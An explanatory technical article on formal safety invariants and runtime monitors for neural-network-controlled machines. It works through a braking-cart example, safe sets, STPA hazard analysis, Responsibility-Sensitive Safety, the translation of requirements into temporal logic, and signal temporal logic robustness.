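# Formal safety invariants for AI-controlled systems and how they are monitored at runtime

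## What a safety invariant is and what a runtime monitor does

A safety invariant is a condition that a system must satisfy at every moment it runs, stated precisely enough for a machine to check. "The robot arm stays at least half a metre from any person" becomes a safety invariant once someone defines how to measure the distance. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the growing record of a running system and reports whether a requirement holds, is broken or is still undecided. The academic field that studies such monitors is called runtime verification. It grew out of a workshop that began in 2001, though Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues note in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that other communities had worked on monitoring long before then under other names.

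Safety invariants and runtime monitors predate modern AI, but they matter more now because neural networks have begun to control machines that can kill people. In July 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 fighter in air tests under human supervision (DARPA, 2026). Nobody can determine what such an agent will do in every situation by examining its internals, but engineers can still make a firm claim about the aircraft if they define an invariant and back it with a monitor.

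### The controller, the plant and the trace

Engineers divide a controlled machine into the controller, which chooses the commands, and the plant, which the commands act on. They use the word "plant" even for an aircraft. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, the plant responds, and the cycle repeats. The state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the plant at one instant in enough detail to work out how it will respond to the next command. Commands have physical limits, such as the maximum force the brakes can apply.

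A cart is rolling along a straight track at 6 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. A neural network drives it and issues a new command every 0.2 s. The cart can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Its state consists of the gap *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*, and the cart must keep *d* ≥ 0.5 m at all times.

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events of one run. For the cart, it is a list of gaps and speeds, with one pair every 0.2 s. For a software agent, it might be a list of tool calls. A requirement can only be checked if the trace contains the relevant data, so a trace of speeds alone can't be used to check a requirement about distance. Some requirements depend on past states as well as the current one. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose yellow lamp must never come on immediately after the red. The monitor has to store the previous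 colour because no single state can violate this rule.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, that "something bad never happens", and contrasts it with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. A complete specification needs both, because a cart that never moves always keeps its distance but does no useful work.

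A violation of a safety requirement happens at a definite moment, and the trace up to that moment is enough to prove it. A trace with no violation can't prove that the requirement will always hold, because the next reading may violate it. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, therefore argue for three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) and call it misleading to report "true" for an "always" requirement merely because nothing has gone wrong yet. For the cart, "inconclusive" is the normal verdict during a healthy run.

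### Why watching is easier than predicting

An engineer can often determine whether a simple hand-written controller is safe before the machine moves. If the rule is "brake fully once the gap falls below 7 m" and the cart never exceeds 6 m/s, a page of algebra covers every case. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training, so it has no such rule to read. If its input is a camera image, there are far more possible inputs than a test programme could cover.

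Tools that prove properties of neural networks compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest contest and still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. A typical task is to show that an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change by less than a set amount. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proven property of a model gives practical assurance only when somebody connects it to the requirements of the whole vehicle. For example, a proof that small changes in the image leave the cart's command unchanged does not show that the command was right, so the cart could still hit a wall. The paper adds that assurance is even harder to get for the large general-purpose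 models now entering vehicles and robots, both because of their size and because nobody can write down in full what they should do.

Some failures must be so rare that confirming their rarity by testing would take too long. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours.

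The monitor has a much smaller job than verification in advance, because it only has to cover the situation the cart is in, not every situation the network might meet. Leucker and Schallhart explain the difference using complexity theory. Verification checks whether all runs of a system satisfy a requirement, while monitoring checks whether the current run does. In a standard formalism, finite automata that may have several possible next steps, every known method for checking all runs can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but a single run can be checked efficiently. The cart's monitor compares two numbers five times a second, which takes the same amount of computation whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. It also works when the controller's maker will not disclose the design.

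A monitor also has the advantage of checking the real machine, while proofs and simulations rely on models that leave things out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. A team formalised 20 requirements for the arm and checked them both in advance and at runtime. The monitors caught faults that the team had deliberately injected. Tests on the physical testbed also showed that the hardware fell short of some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

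A runtime monitor checks only the runs it observes, so a run without violations does not establish that later runs will satisfy the invariant. It also detects violations only once the system is already operating.

### Checking, reporting and intervening

What happens after the verdict therefore matters. Proofs and tests before deployment find faults while nobody is at risk. A monitor that only reports finds them during operation, then writes to a log, sounds an alarm or alerts an operator, leaving the response to someone else. A monitor that enforces the invariant changes what the machine does.

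Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to detection and treat anything that acts on the result as an extension of it. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that their own community disagrees on the terms, and that some people take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to be passive. A taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) uses the neutral term "reaction" for any effect a monitor has on the running system. Runtime assurance is the name for the full arrangement, in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller's commands and replaces them where needed.

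Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that shows why a monitor may need to act as well as warn. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm played "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. These warnings were correct but could not help, because the only person able to act on them was unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, saved the pilot. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

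The controller in that case was a human, but the same arrangement works for a neural network. The mechanism sits between the controller and the plant. At each cycle it reads the current state and the controller's proposed command, passes the command on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one, ideally as close to the original as possible. Because the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller works, Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the safety proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. This is probably the strongest argument for the approach when developers retrain a network every few weeks.

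Runtime assurance is also easy to oversell. The same authors say that it should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, says that the guarantee is limited by the model of the machine, the assumptions about uncertainty and the set of states that the mechanism treats as safe. Suppose the track is wet and the cart's brakes slow it at 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² that the mechanism assumes. From 6 m/s, the cart now needs 6 m to stop instead of 4.5 m. The mechanism will still let it run to within 5 m of the obstacle before braking, so the cart will hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s even though every check ran correctly.

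### The constraint set and the safe set

An enforcement mechanism has to act before the limit is violated, and the cart's stopping distance determines how early. A body that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*b* before it stops. At 6 m/s with full brakes, the cart travels 36/8 = 4.5 m. With the 0.5 m of clearance, it needs a gap of 5 m.

Now suppose the cart is 3 m from the obstacle, still moving at 6 m/s. It meets the stated requirement with 2.5 m to spare, but it can no longer avoid breaking the limit. Even if the brakes come on fully at that instant, the cart passes the half-metre mark half a second later at 4 m/s and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

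The constraint set contains the states that do not break the stated limit at this instant. For the cart, these are the states with *d* ≥ 0.5. The safe set contains the states from which some available control can keep the system in the constraint set forever. For the cart rolling forward, these are the states with *d* ≥ 0.5 + *v*²/8. At 3 m and 6 m/s, the cart is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. To be safe at 3 m, it could move no faster than about 4.5 m/s.

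The boundary falls exactly there because full braking shortens the gap and the remaining stopping distance at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. A cart with no margin that brakes fully will therefore stop exactly 0.5 m from the obstacle. Any gentler command shortens the gap faster than it shortens the stopping distance, so the margin shrinks. No command can increase the margin while the cart is rolling forward, so a cart that has left the safe set cannot return to it before breaking the limit. Reverse gear would not help, since the cart would first have to stop.

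Suppose the network never brakes and the cart holds 6 m/s from a gap of 6.6 m. The trace then looks like this.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | In the constraint set? | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 6.6 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | yes | no |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 1.2 | 0 (collision at 1.1 s) | no | no |

A monitor that compares the gap with 0.5 m detects no violation for a full second and raises its first alarm 0.1 s after the crash. A monitor that checks the safe set raises the alarm at 0.4 s, which is still too late to keep the limit. Full braking would have worked at the 0.2 s reading but not at any later one. At 0.2 s, the cart could have stopped 0.9 m from the obstacle, with 0.4 m to spare. The cart was still inside the safe set at that reading, so a mechanism can prevent the violation only if it allows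 for what the cart can do before the next command.

In this example, whether the verdict is "undecided" also depends on what the monitor knows about the brakes. At 3 m, a monitor with no information about them has to leave the verdict open, because it is logically possible that the next reading will show the cart standing still. A monitor that includes the braking limit can already give the verdict "broken", because every continuation the cart can physically produce breaks the requirement. That leaves about half a second to limit the consequences.

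Researchers use different terms for this distinction. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for any part of the constraint set that a given controller never leaves, and "viability kernel" for the largest one achievable. Derajić separates "collision-free" states from "safe" ones, and roboticists call states that are collision-free but not safe "inevitable collision states". They all want forward invariance, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines as the property that a trajectory starting in the set stays in it at all future times. If the set also lies within the constraints, a system that starts in it stays safe.

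The cart is a simple example because its state has only two numbers and its safe set can be written in one line of algebra. A robot among moving people has no such formula. Its safe set depends on its heading and on the motion of everyone nearby, and changes with each new observation. Derajić notes that computing such a set once with an exact model can take seconds to minutes, even for robots with few state variables, while the robot has to decide within fractions of a second.

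Work on a real system starts with the hazards, because a monitor can only check the limit it has been given, and engineers derive that limit, such as the cart's 0.5 m, from the hazards. They then write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, prove that the plant can satisfy it, and verify what they can of the network itself. Next they build the monitor, allow for sensor errors, and choose the response, often a simple backup controller that takes over. Software agents that use tools need their own version of these steps because they have no braking distance to calculate. Finally, engineers measure how often the monitor is wrong and set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

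## Deriving safety requirements from hazards

The right goal for the cart is that nobody gets hurt, but no program can check that. A monitor needs a condition on signals it can read, such as the gap and the speed. Engineers derive such conditions from the goal through hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations in which a system could cause harm.

Many older methods of hazard analysis begin with the parts that might break. A neural network may drive a cart into a wall with no part broken, so a list of failures would miss that hazard. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the commands in a system and looks for circumstances that would make each one dangerous. In a 2025 thesis on semi-automatic trains for a Japanese high-speed line, Wataru Suzuki used STPA to find dangerous cases in which every component worked, such as a train departing with a passenger undetected between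 the train and the platform doors. A 2023 paper by Bowers and Thomas applies STPA to an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

### STPA applied to the cart

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. In the first, the engineer lists the losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. For the cart, these are injury to a person and damage to the cart or its surroundings.

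The engineer then names the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The cart's main hazard is being closer to the obstacle than a minimum distance. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is a possible cause of this hazard, and neither does "a person leans towards the track", because the cart's designers cannot control it. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

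Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the cart must keep the minimum distance from the obstacle. To set that minimum, suppose the obstacle is a workbench, a person working there can lean 0.4 m towards the cart, and a load can stick out 0.1 m beyond the cart's front. The minimum is then 0.5 m, and the constraint becomes *d* ≥ 0.5. If loads later stick out further, the minimum must increase.

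The second step is to draw a diagram of which parts of the system command which others and what information comes back. The network sends commands to the motor and brakes, and the sensors return the gap and the speed. A human supervisor above the network can start and stop the cart.

In the third step, the engineer takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which for the cart's brake command look like this:

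- The network does not brake although the gap has shrunk to the stopping distance plus 0.5 m.
- The network brakes when it should not, for example so hard that an unsecured load slides off, or it brakes too gently for the gap that remains.
- The network brakes too late. At 6 m/s, full braking from a gap of 4.2 m can no longer keep the limit.
- The network releases the brakes before the cart has stopped.

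Each entry has to name the circumstances, because braking is dangerous in some and essential in others. The circumstances must be the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns such entries into requirements of the form "Controller X shall provide command Y when D". For the cart, this gives "the network shall command full braking when the gap is no greater than the stopping distance plus 0.5 m". Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but that covers only the ways a command can go wrong, so the engineer still has to identify the circumstances.

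The fourth step is to identify why a dangerous command might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brake controller. The wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid operation, and the controller then stops braking because it treats the aircraft as stopped. Similarly, if the cart's wheels lock on a wet track, a wheel sensor reports zero speed while the cart slides. A monitor that computes the required gap as 0.5 + *v*²/8 from that reading will require only 0.5 m and report no violation. The remedy for this fault in the monitor is a speed measurement that does not depend on the wheels.

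The results fit in a table. Applying the same procedure to the start command gives the second hazard, a cart that moves while somebody is loading it.

| Hazard | Invariant | Assumption | Signal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart is within 0.5 m of the obstacle | *d* ≥ 0.5 + *v*²/8 | The track has enough grip for braking at 4 m/s² | Wheel speed and independent ground speed, track moisture |
| Same | Same | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² on command | Brake command, measured deceleration |
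| Same | Same | The obstacle does not move towards the cart | Change in the gap, ground speed |
| Cart moves during loading | Speed is zero while the loading gate is open | Nobody can reach the cart while the gate is closed | Gate switch, ground speed |

### Why each assumption needs its own monitor

The number 8 in the invariant is twice the assumed braking rate. The gap monitor uses this number in every calculation but never tests it, so it cannot detect when the assumed rate is wrong. This happened on the wet track in the previous section, where the cart hit the obstacle although every check ran correctly.

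A moving obstacle can similarly cause a collision even when the cart starts in the safe set. Suppose the cart is travelling at 6 m/s with a gap of exactly 5 m, the edge of the safe set, when the workbench starts rolling towards it at 1 m/s. Even if the cart immediately brakes fully, they collide one second later, with the cart still moving at 2 m/s.

A separate check can detect early that an obstacle is moving toward the cart. If the obstacle is stationary, a cart at a steady 6 m/s closes the gap by 1.2 m in each 0.2 s cycle. If the gap shrinks by 1.4 m, the obstacle is approaching at 1 m/s. Brake force is harder to check because it can be measured only while the cart is braking. The engineer can schedule a test stop at the start of each shift and compare measured with commanded deceleration whenever the cart brakes. Grip can change between stops, so checking it also requires a moisture sensor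 or a comparison of wheel speed with ground speed.

The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how assumptions can lapse without anyone noticing. Both the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, and the controller on the ground could instruct a crew. According to Leveson and Thomas, the designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would obey it whenever the two disagreed, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. The control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for some time, the airline had long failed to provide the training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking.

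They recommend recording how and when somebody will check each assumption, and what to do if it no longer holds. Not every check has to run continuously. For example, the assumption that a person can lean 0.4 m needs rechecking only when somebody rearranges the workplace.

### From single components to the whole operation

The cart's assumptions concern things ranging from one switch to the layout of a building. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, sorts such properties into five levels. The first three come from aviation standards, and the paper adds the upper two for autonomous aircraft. The table pairs the paper's examples with equivalents for the cart.

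| Level | Aircraft example | Cart equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Item: a single component | The lidar, a laser distance sensor, produces a value every second | The distance sensor produces a value every 0.2 s |
| System: several related components | Acceleration added up over one second matches the change in velocity | The change in the gap matches the ground speed |
| Aircraft: several systems together | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | After a full brake command, the cart slows at 4 m/s² |
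| Mission: the current task | The aircraft passes waypoints A and B in that order before reaching G | The cart collects its load before it goes to the workbench |
| Operation: the rules for every mission | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 s | The cart runs only on a dry track and never above 6 m/s |

The operation level most closely matches what car engineers call the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Much of the safety argument can depend on these conditions. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that falls out of the sky about once every thousand hours. Flying this unsafe drone may still be safe if it flies only over unpopulated areas. The drone must then stay within those areas, and this requirement becomes an invariant with its own monitor, known as a geofence.

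The levels also help an engineer trace a fault. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) explains that aviation standards require links in both directions, from each aircraft-level requirement down to the components that fulfil it and back up through the tests. If the cart brakes too weakly, the engineer can follow such links to the brakes and the track, and from there to every invariant that relies on them.

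### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some industries have published invariants that an engineer can adopt. The best-known set for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

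The longitudinal rule sets the minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane. It assumes a bad case: the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car first accelerates for its whole response time and only then brakes. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. Let *t* be the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* the braking that the rear car is sure to apply, and *c* the hardest braking of the front car. The minimum distance is

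*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the front car.

For the cart, *u* is zero, *t* is 0.2 s, *a* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 4 m/s². At 6 m/s the formula gives 1.2 + 0.04 + 5.12 = 6.36 m, and adding the 0.5 m clearance makes 6.86 m. This is 1.86 m more than the 5 m at which the safe set begins at the same speed, and the extra distance covers what the network could do before the next command.

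The safety of the formula depends on its parameters. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car can be relied on to brake at no less than 4 m/s², the minimum distance is 79 m. At 6 m/s² it is 39 m, and at 8 m/s² it is 19 m. The mathematics is valid in all three cases, so a manufacturer that assumes 8 m/s² can claim to follow RSS even though its car could hit the one in front on a wet road. If it assumes 4 m/s², the car will keep dropping back as others merge into the gap. RSS usefully makes these assumptions explicit, but someone still has to justify the values and monitor them.

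### Three ways to write the requirement down

A monitor usually needs the requirement in temporal logic, whose notation the next section explains. Few engineers can write temporal logic fluently, so researchers have developed ways to produce the formulas from other forms of input.

Engineers can write safety requirements in structured English. NASA's requirements tool FRET accepts sentences in a restricted language called FRETish, which has set places for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. For example, a requirement might read "The cart shall always satisfy gap >= 0.5". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) explains that FRET converts these sentences into temporal logic and passes them to other tools for analysis. Because each sentence pattern has a fixed translation, the same sentence always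 yields the same formula. The drawbacks are that engineers must learn the language and its boundary cases, and that most existing requirements documents are in ordinary prose.

Another approach, specification mining, extracts formulas from recorded runs, which is useful when a requirement depends on something the machine cannot measure. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) simulated a car using a camera to follow another car. A run counted as safe if the true distance between the two stayed between 5 and 15 m, a distance available from the simulator but not to the car. They labelled 2,000 runs as safe or unsafe, cut the last 100 time steps from each, and had a program search for short formulas over the car's own signals that separated the two groups. They then classified each new run by a vote of ten such formulas.

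In a test on 400 new runs, the mined monitors caught an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe runs, and about 95% of their alarms were correct. Two earlier methods caught none and a third caught two, yet all three were at least 80% accurate because most runs were safe and they classified nearly every run as safe. Producing the mined monitors took about 16 hours of computing, done once before deployment.

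One of the mined formulas requires the number of black pixels in the image to stay below 38 from some point in the run onwards, since too many black pixels mean that the car is too close to something black. The formula depends on the lead car being black and would probably be useless behind a white one. An engineer can spot this weakness because the formula is short. One of the earlier methods produced decision trees with up to 200 nodes, in which such a flaw would be easy to miss. Mining does not replace hazard analysis, since Nesterini and colleagues had to supply the limits of 5 and 15 m themselves.

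The third approach is to have a language model translate ordinary prose into formulas. Its output can be well-formed, meaning that a program can read it as a formula, but still be incorrect. For example, the obvious translation of "the cart must not move until the operator gives clearance" uses the standard "until" operator, which also requires that clearance eventually be given. If the operator never gives it, the run violates the formula even though the cart stays still. A formula with a weaker form of "until" is also well-formed, and it allows the cart to wait indefinitely.

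The gap between how many translations are well-formed and how many have the right meaning can be large. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a language for planning problems had the right meaning. These figures date from the time of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The survey also describes this pattern for temporal logic, where most of the output is well-formed but much less of it is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which tests the translation of complex requirements from several fields into temporal logic, therefore scores form and meaning separately and uses equivalence in meaning as its main measure.

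These percentages are weak evidence about the best current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They collected 450 formulas, judged each by hand, and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for this work without special training. Fifteen requirements are too few to show how often a model will fail on a safety-critical project, and newer models have since appeared.

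*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that guarantees well-formed formulas by replacing free text generation with multiple-choice questions. Given an instruction to visit one place and never enter another, a small classifier decides whether the instruction contains a "visit" and an "avoid" and which place belongs to each. A fixed program then assembles the formula from these answers. On a benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model trained on the same data, with about a tenth of the computing time and energy. But the classifier can still choose a wrong answer, and the translation will also be wrong if the program cannot build the intended formula.

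Numbers are another difficulty. The cart's invariants consist almost entirely of measured signals, units and thresholds, but *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most research on translation leaves these out and uses statements that are either true or false.

### Checking the finished specification

An engineer can check the formulas for mistakes before building a monitor, whether a person or a program wrote them. A consistency check tests whether any trace could satisfy all the requirements together. If the cart must stay at least 0.5 m from the workbench but must also dock 0.3 m from it, no trace can satisfy both requirements, and a program can report the conflict.

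Some conflicts between requirements cannot be found by logic alone. On a real track, no controller could satisfy both "the gap is always at least 0.5 m" and "the speed is always at least 1 m/s towards the obstacle", but the formulas do not contradict each other because nothing in them connects speed with distance. A realizability check, which FRET supports, tests whether some controller could meet the requirements whatever the environment does. To catch this conflict, the check also needs a description of how the cart moves.

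A formula can also be true only because its condition never applies, which logicians call vacuity. Suppose an engineer writes "whenever the speed exceeds 20, the cart brakes within 0.2 s", meaning 20 kilometres per hour, but the speed signal is in metres per second. The cart never exceeds 6 m/s, so every run satisfies the requirement and a monitor would report no violations, even in runs that end in a crash. The engineer can detect the mistake by using a program to search for a possible run in which the condition applies. *NeuroNL2LTL* includes similar automatic checks, which reject trivial formulas and formulas that no trace can satisfy.

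Neither check shows whether a formula means what its author intended. Engineers test this with example traces, which are short runs whose correct verdict they already know. The run in the previous section, in which the cart held 6 m/s from a gap of 6.6 m, should violate the safe-set invariant at 0.4 s. A run that ends exactly 0.5 m from the obstacle should pass, but it will fail if someone has typed ">" instead of "≥". When two people or two models have produced different formulas for the same sentence, a program can search for a trace on which the formulas give different verdicts. People who cannot read temporal logic can still judge a trace, for example by deciding whether a cart that waits forever has broken the rule.

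Examples cover only what somebody has thought of, so some teams also search for new situations. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored a pedestrian detector in simulated rain, fog and glare. Their specification required it to keep detecting each nearby pedestrian with high confidence. The detector broke the underlying safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

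Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". This can be checked in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is known. A car on the road has only its sensors, so the engineer must return to the last column of the hazard table and find a signal that can reveal the mistake, perhaps from a different sensor.

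## Writing a requirement in temporal logic

Requirements such as "the cart must not move until the operator gives clearance" describe how a run unfolds over time. Temporal logic adds a few symbols for this that ordinary algebra lacks. A formula written with these symbols has one exact meaning for every possible trace, and a program can build a monitor from it.

### Always, eventually and until

The most common starting point is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "the cart is moving" are true or false, and four operators connect the steps.

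| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* (G *p*) | *p* holds now and at every later step | The cart always keeps its distance |
| eventually *p* (F *p*) | *p* holds now or at some later step | The cart eventually reaches the workbench |
| *p* until *q* (*p* U *q*) | *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that | The cart stands still until the operator gives clearance |
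| next *p* (X *p*) | *p* holds at the next step | The brakes are on at the next reading |

LTL needs only two temporal operators, "until" and "next". "Eventually *p*" is shorthand for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is shorthand for "not eventually not *p*".

Engineers can nest the operators, and the order matters. "Always eventually at the charger" means that the cart keeps returning to the charger, however long the run lasts. "Eventually always at the charger" means that it arrives at some point and never leaves again.

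This definition of "until" caused the translation error in the previous section. The weaker version, "(still until cleared) or always still", lets the cart wait forever.

### Adding deadlines and measurements

Suppose the cart must brake after a warning. In LTL, an engineer can write this as

always (warning → eventually brake)

where the arrow means "if … then". A network that brakes an hour after the warning satisfies this formula. LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps. With a reading every 0.2 s, "within 0.4 s" means at the current reading or one of the next two:

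always (warning → (brake or next brake or next next brake))

Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that such formulas become cumbersome for long delays. At a thousand readings per second, this one would need 401 cases. It is simpler to attach the time limit to the operator:

always (warning → eventually within [0, 0.4 s] brake)

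Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, has such intervals. It also treats time as continuous, so an event may fall between two readings. Its other addition to LTL is that a basic statement can compare a measured quantity with a number. The cart's safe-set invariant becomes

always (*d* − *v*²/8 ≥ 0.5)

### Robustness

With numbers in the formula, a monitor can report by how much a trace satisfies or violates it. This number is the robustness of the trace, positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. The calculation starts with the comparisons and works outwards:

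- The robustness of "*x* ≥ *c*" is *x* − *c*, and that of "*x* ≤ *c*" is *c* − *x*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For "*p* until *q*", consider each moment in the interval at which *q* might end the wait. Take the smaller of *q*'s robustness at that moment and the lowest robustness of *p* before it. The result is the largest of these values.

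"Always" needs the minimum because a single bad moment is enough to violate it, while "eventually" needs only one good moment.

Here is a run in which the cart approaches at 6 m/s and brakes fully from 0.2 s onwards.

| Time (s) | Gap *d* (m) | Speed *v* (m/s) | *v*²/8 (m) | Margin *d* − *v*²/8 − 0.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 8.00 | 6.0 | 4.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.80 | 6.0 | 4.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.68 | 5.2 | 3.38 | 1.8 |
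| 0.6 | 4.72 | 4.4 | 2.42 | 1.8 |

The robustness is the smallest margin, 1.8 m. As in the first section, full braking holds the margin constant, so if the cart keeps braking, it will stop 2.3 m from the obstacle, which is the required 0.5 m plus the 1.8 m margin.

The simpler formula "always *d* ≥ 0.5" has a robustness of 4.22 m on the same four readings. That value falls as the cart rolls on and reaches 1.8 m only when the cart stops. The safe-set formula's robustness is 1.8 m as soon as the brakes come on, so it is much more useful as a warning. In the run from the first section, where the cart never braked, the safe-set formula's robustness drops to −0.8 m at 0.4 s, while the simpler formula's is still 3.7 m.

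Bartocci and colleagues give two guarantees for robustness. If it is not zero, its sign agrees with the true-or-false verdict. If it is positive, the trace would still satisfy the formula after any change to the signal smaller than the robustness. For the cart, the signal is *d* − *v*²/8, so an error of less than 1.8 m in the gap alone would not change the verdict. Speed errors have a larger effect because the formula squares the speed. If the cart were really travelling at 7.1 m/s at the 0.2 s reading instead of 6 m/s, the robustness would fall from 1.8 m to about zero.

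The braking deadline also has a robustness value. Suppose the rule requires a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² within 0.4 s of a warning, and a warning sounds at 0.2 s. The cart's deceleration is 0 at that reading and 4 m/s² at the next two, so the margins are −3, 1 and 1 m/s². "Eventually" takes the largest margin, so the cart meets the deadline with 1 m/s² to spare. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, so an engineer who uses it to join this rule to the distance rule first needs to put 1 m/s² and 1.8 m on a common scale.

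This cart could meet the braking deadline and still leave the safe set. At 6 m/s, the cart would travel 2.4 m if the network used the full 0.4 s before braking, but the margin at the warning was only 1.8 m. For the braking rule to keep the cart in the safe set at a steady 6 m/s, the warning has to sound while the margin is at least 2.4 m.

Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so it ignores how often or for how long a requirement is violated. A run that is 0.1 m short at one reading scores the same as one that is 0.1 m short at every reading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add that STL cannot express limits on total time. One of their examples is an electrical standard that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total during any minute. They extend STL with an operator that adds up how long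 a condition holds and compares the total with a threshold.

Later sections cover how a monitor updates robustness as readings arrive and how it can estimate robustness for readings still to come.

### What a finite trace can settle

LTL formulas are defined over infinite runs, but a monitor has only a finite trace. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) deals with this by considering every way the run could continue. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A finite trace with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix, and one with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix. A monitor that follows this definition has to report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet.

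The usual calculation of robustness on a finite trace treats the last reading as the end of the run, so "always" holds if nothing has violated it yet. The cart's robustness is 1.8 m, but the verdict is still "inconclusive" because a later reading could lower the minimum.

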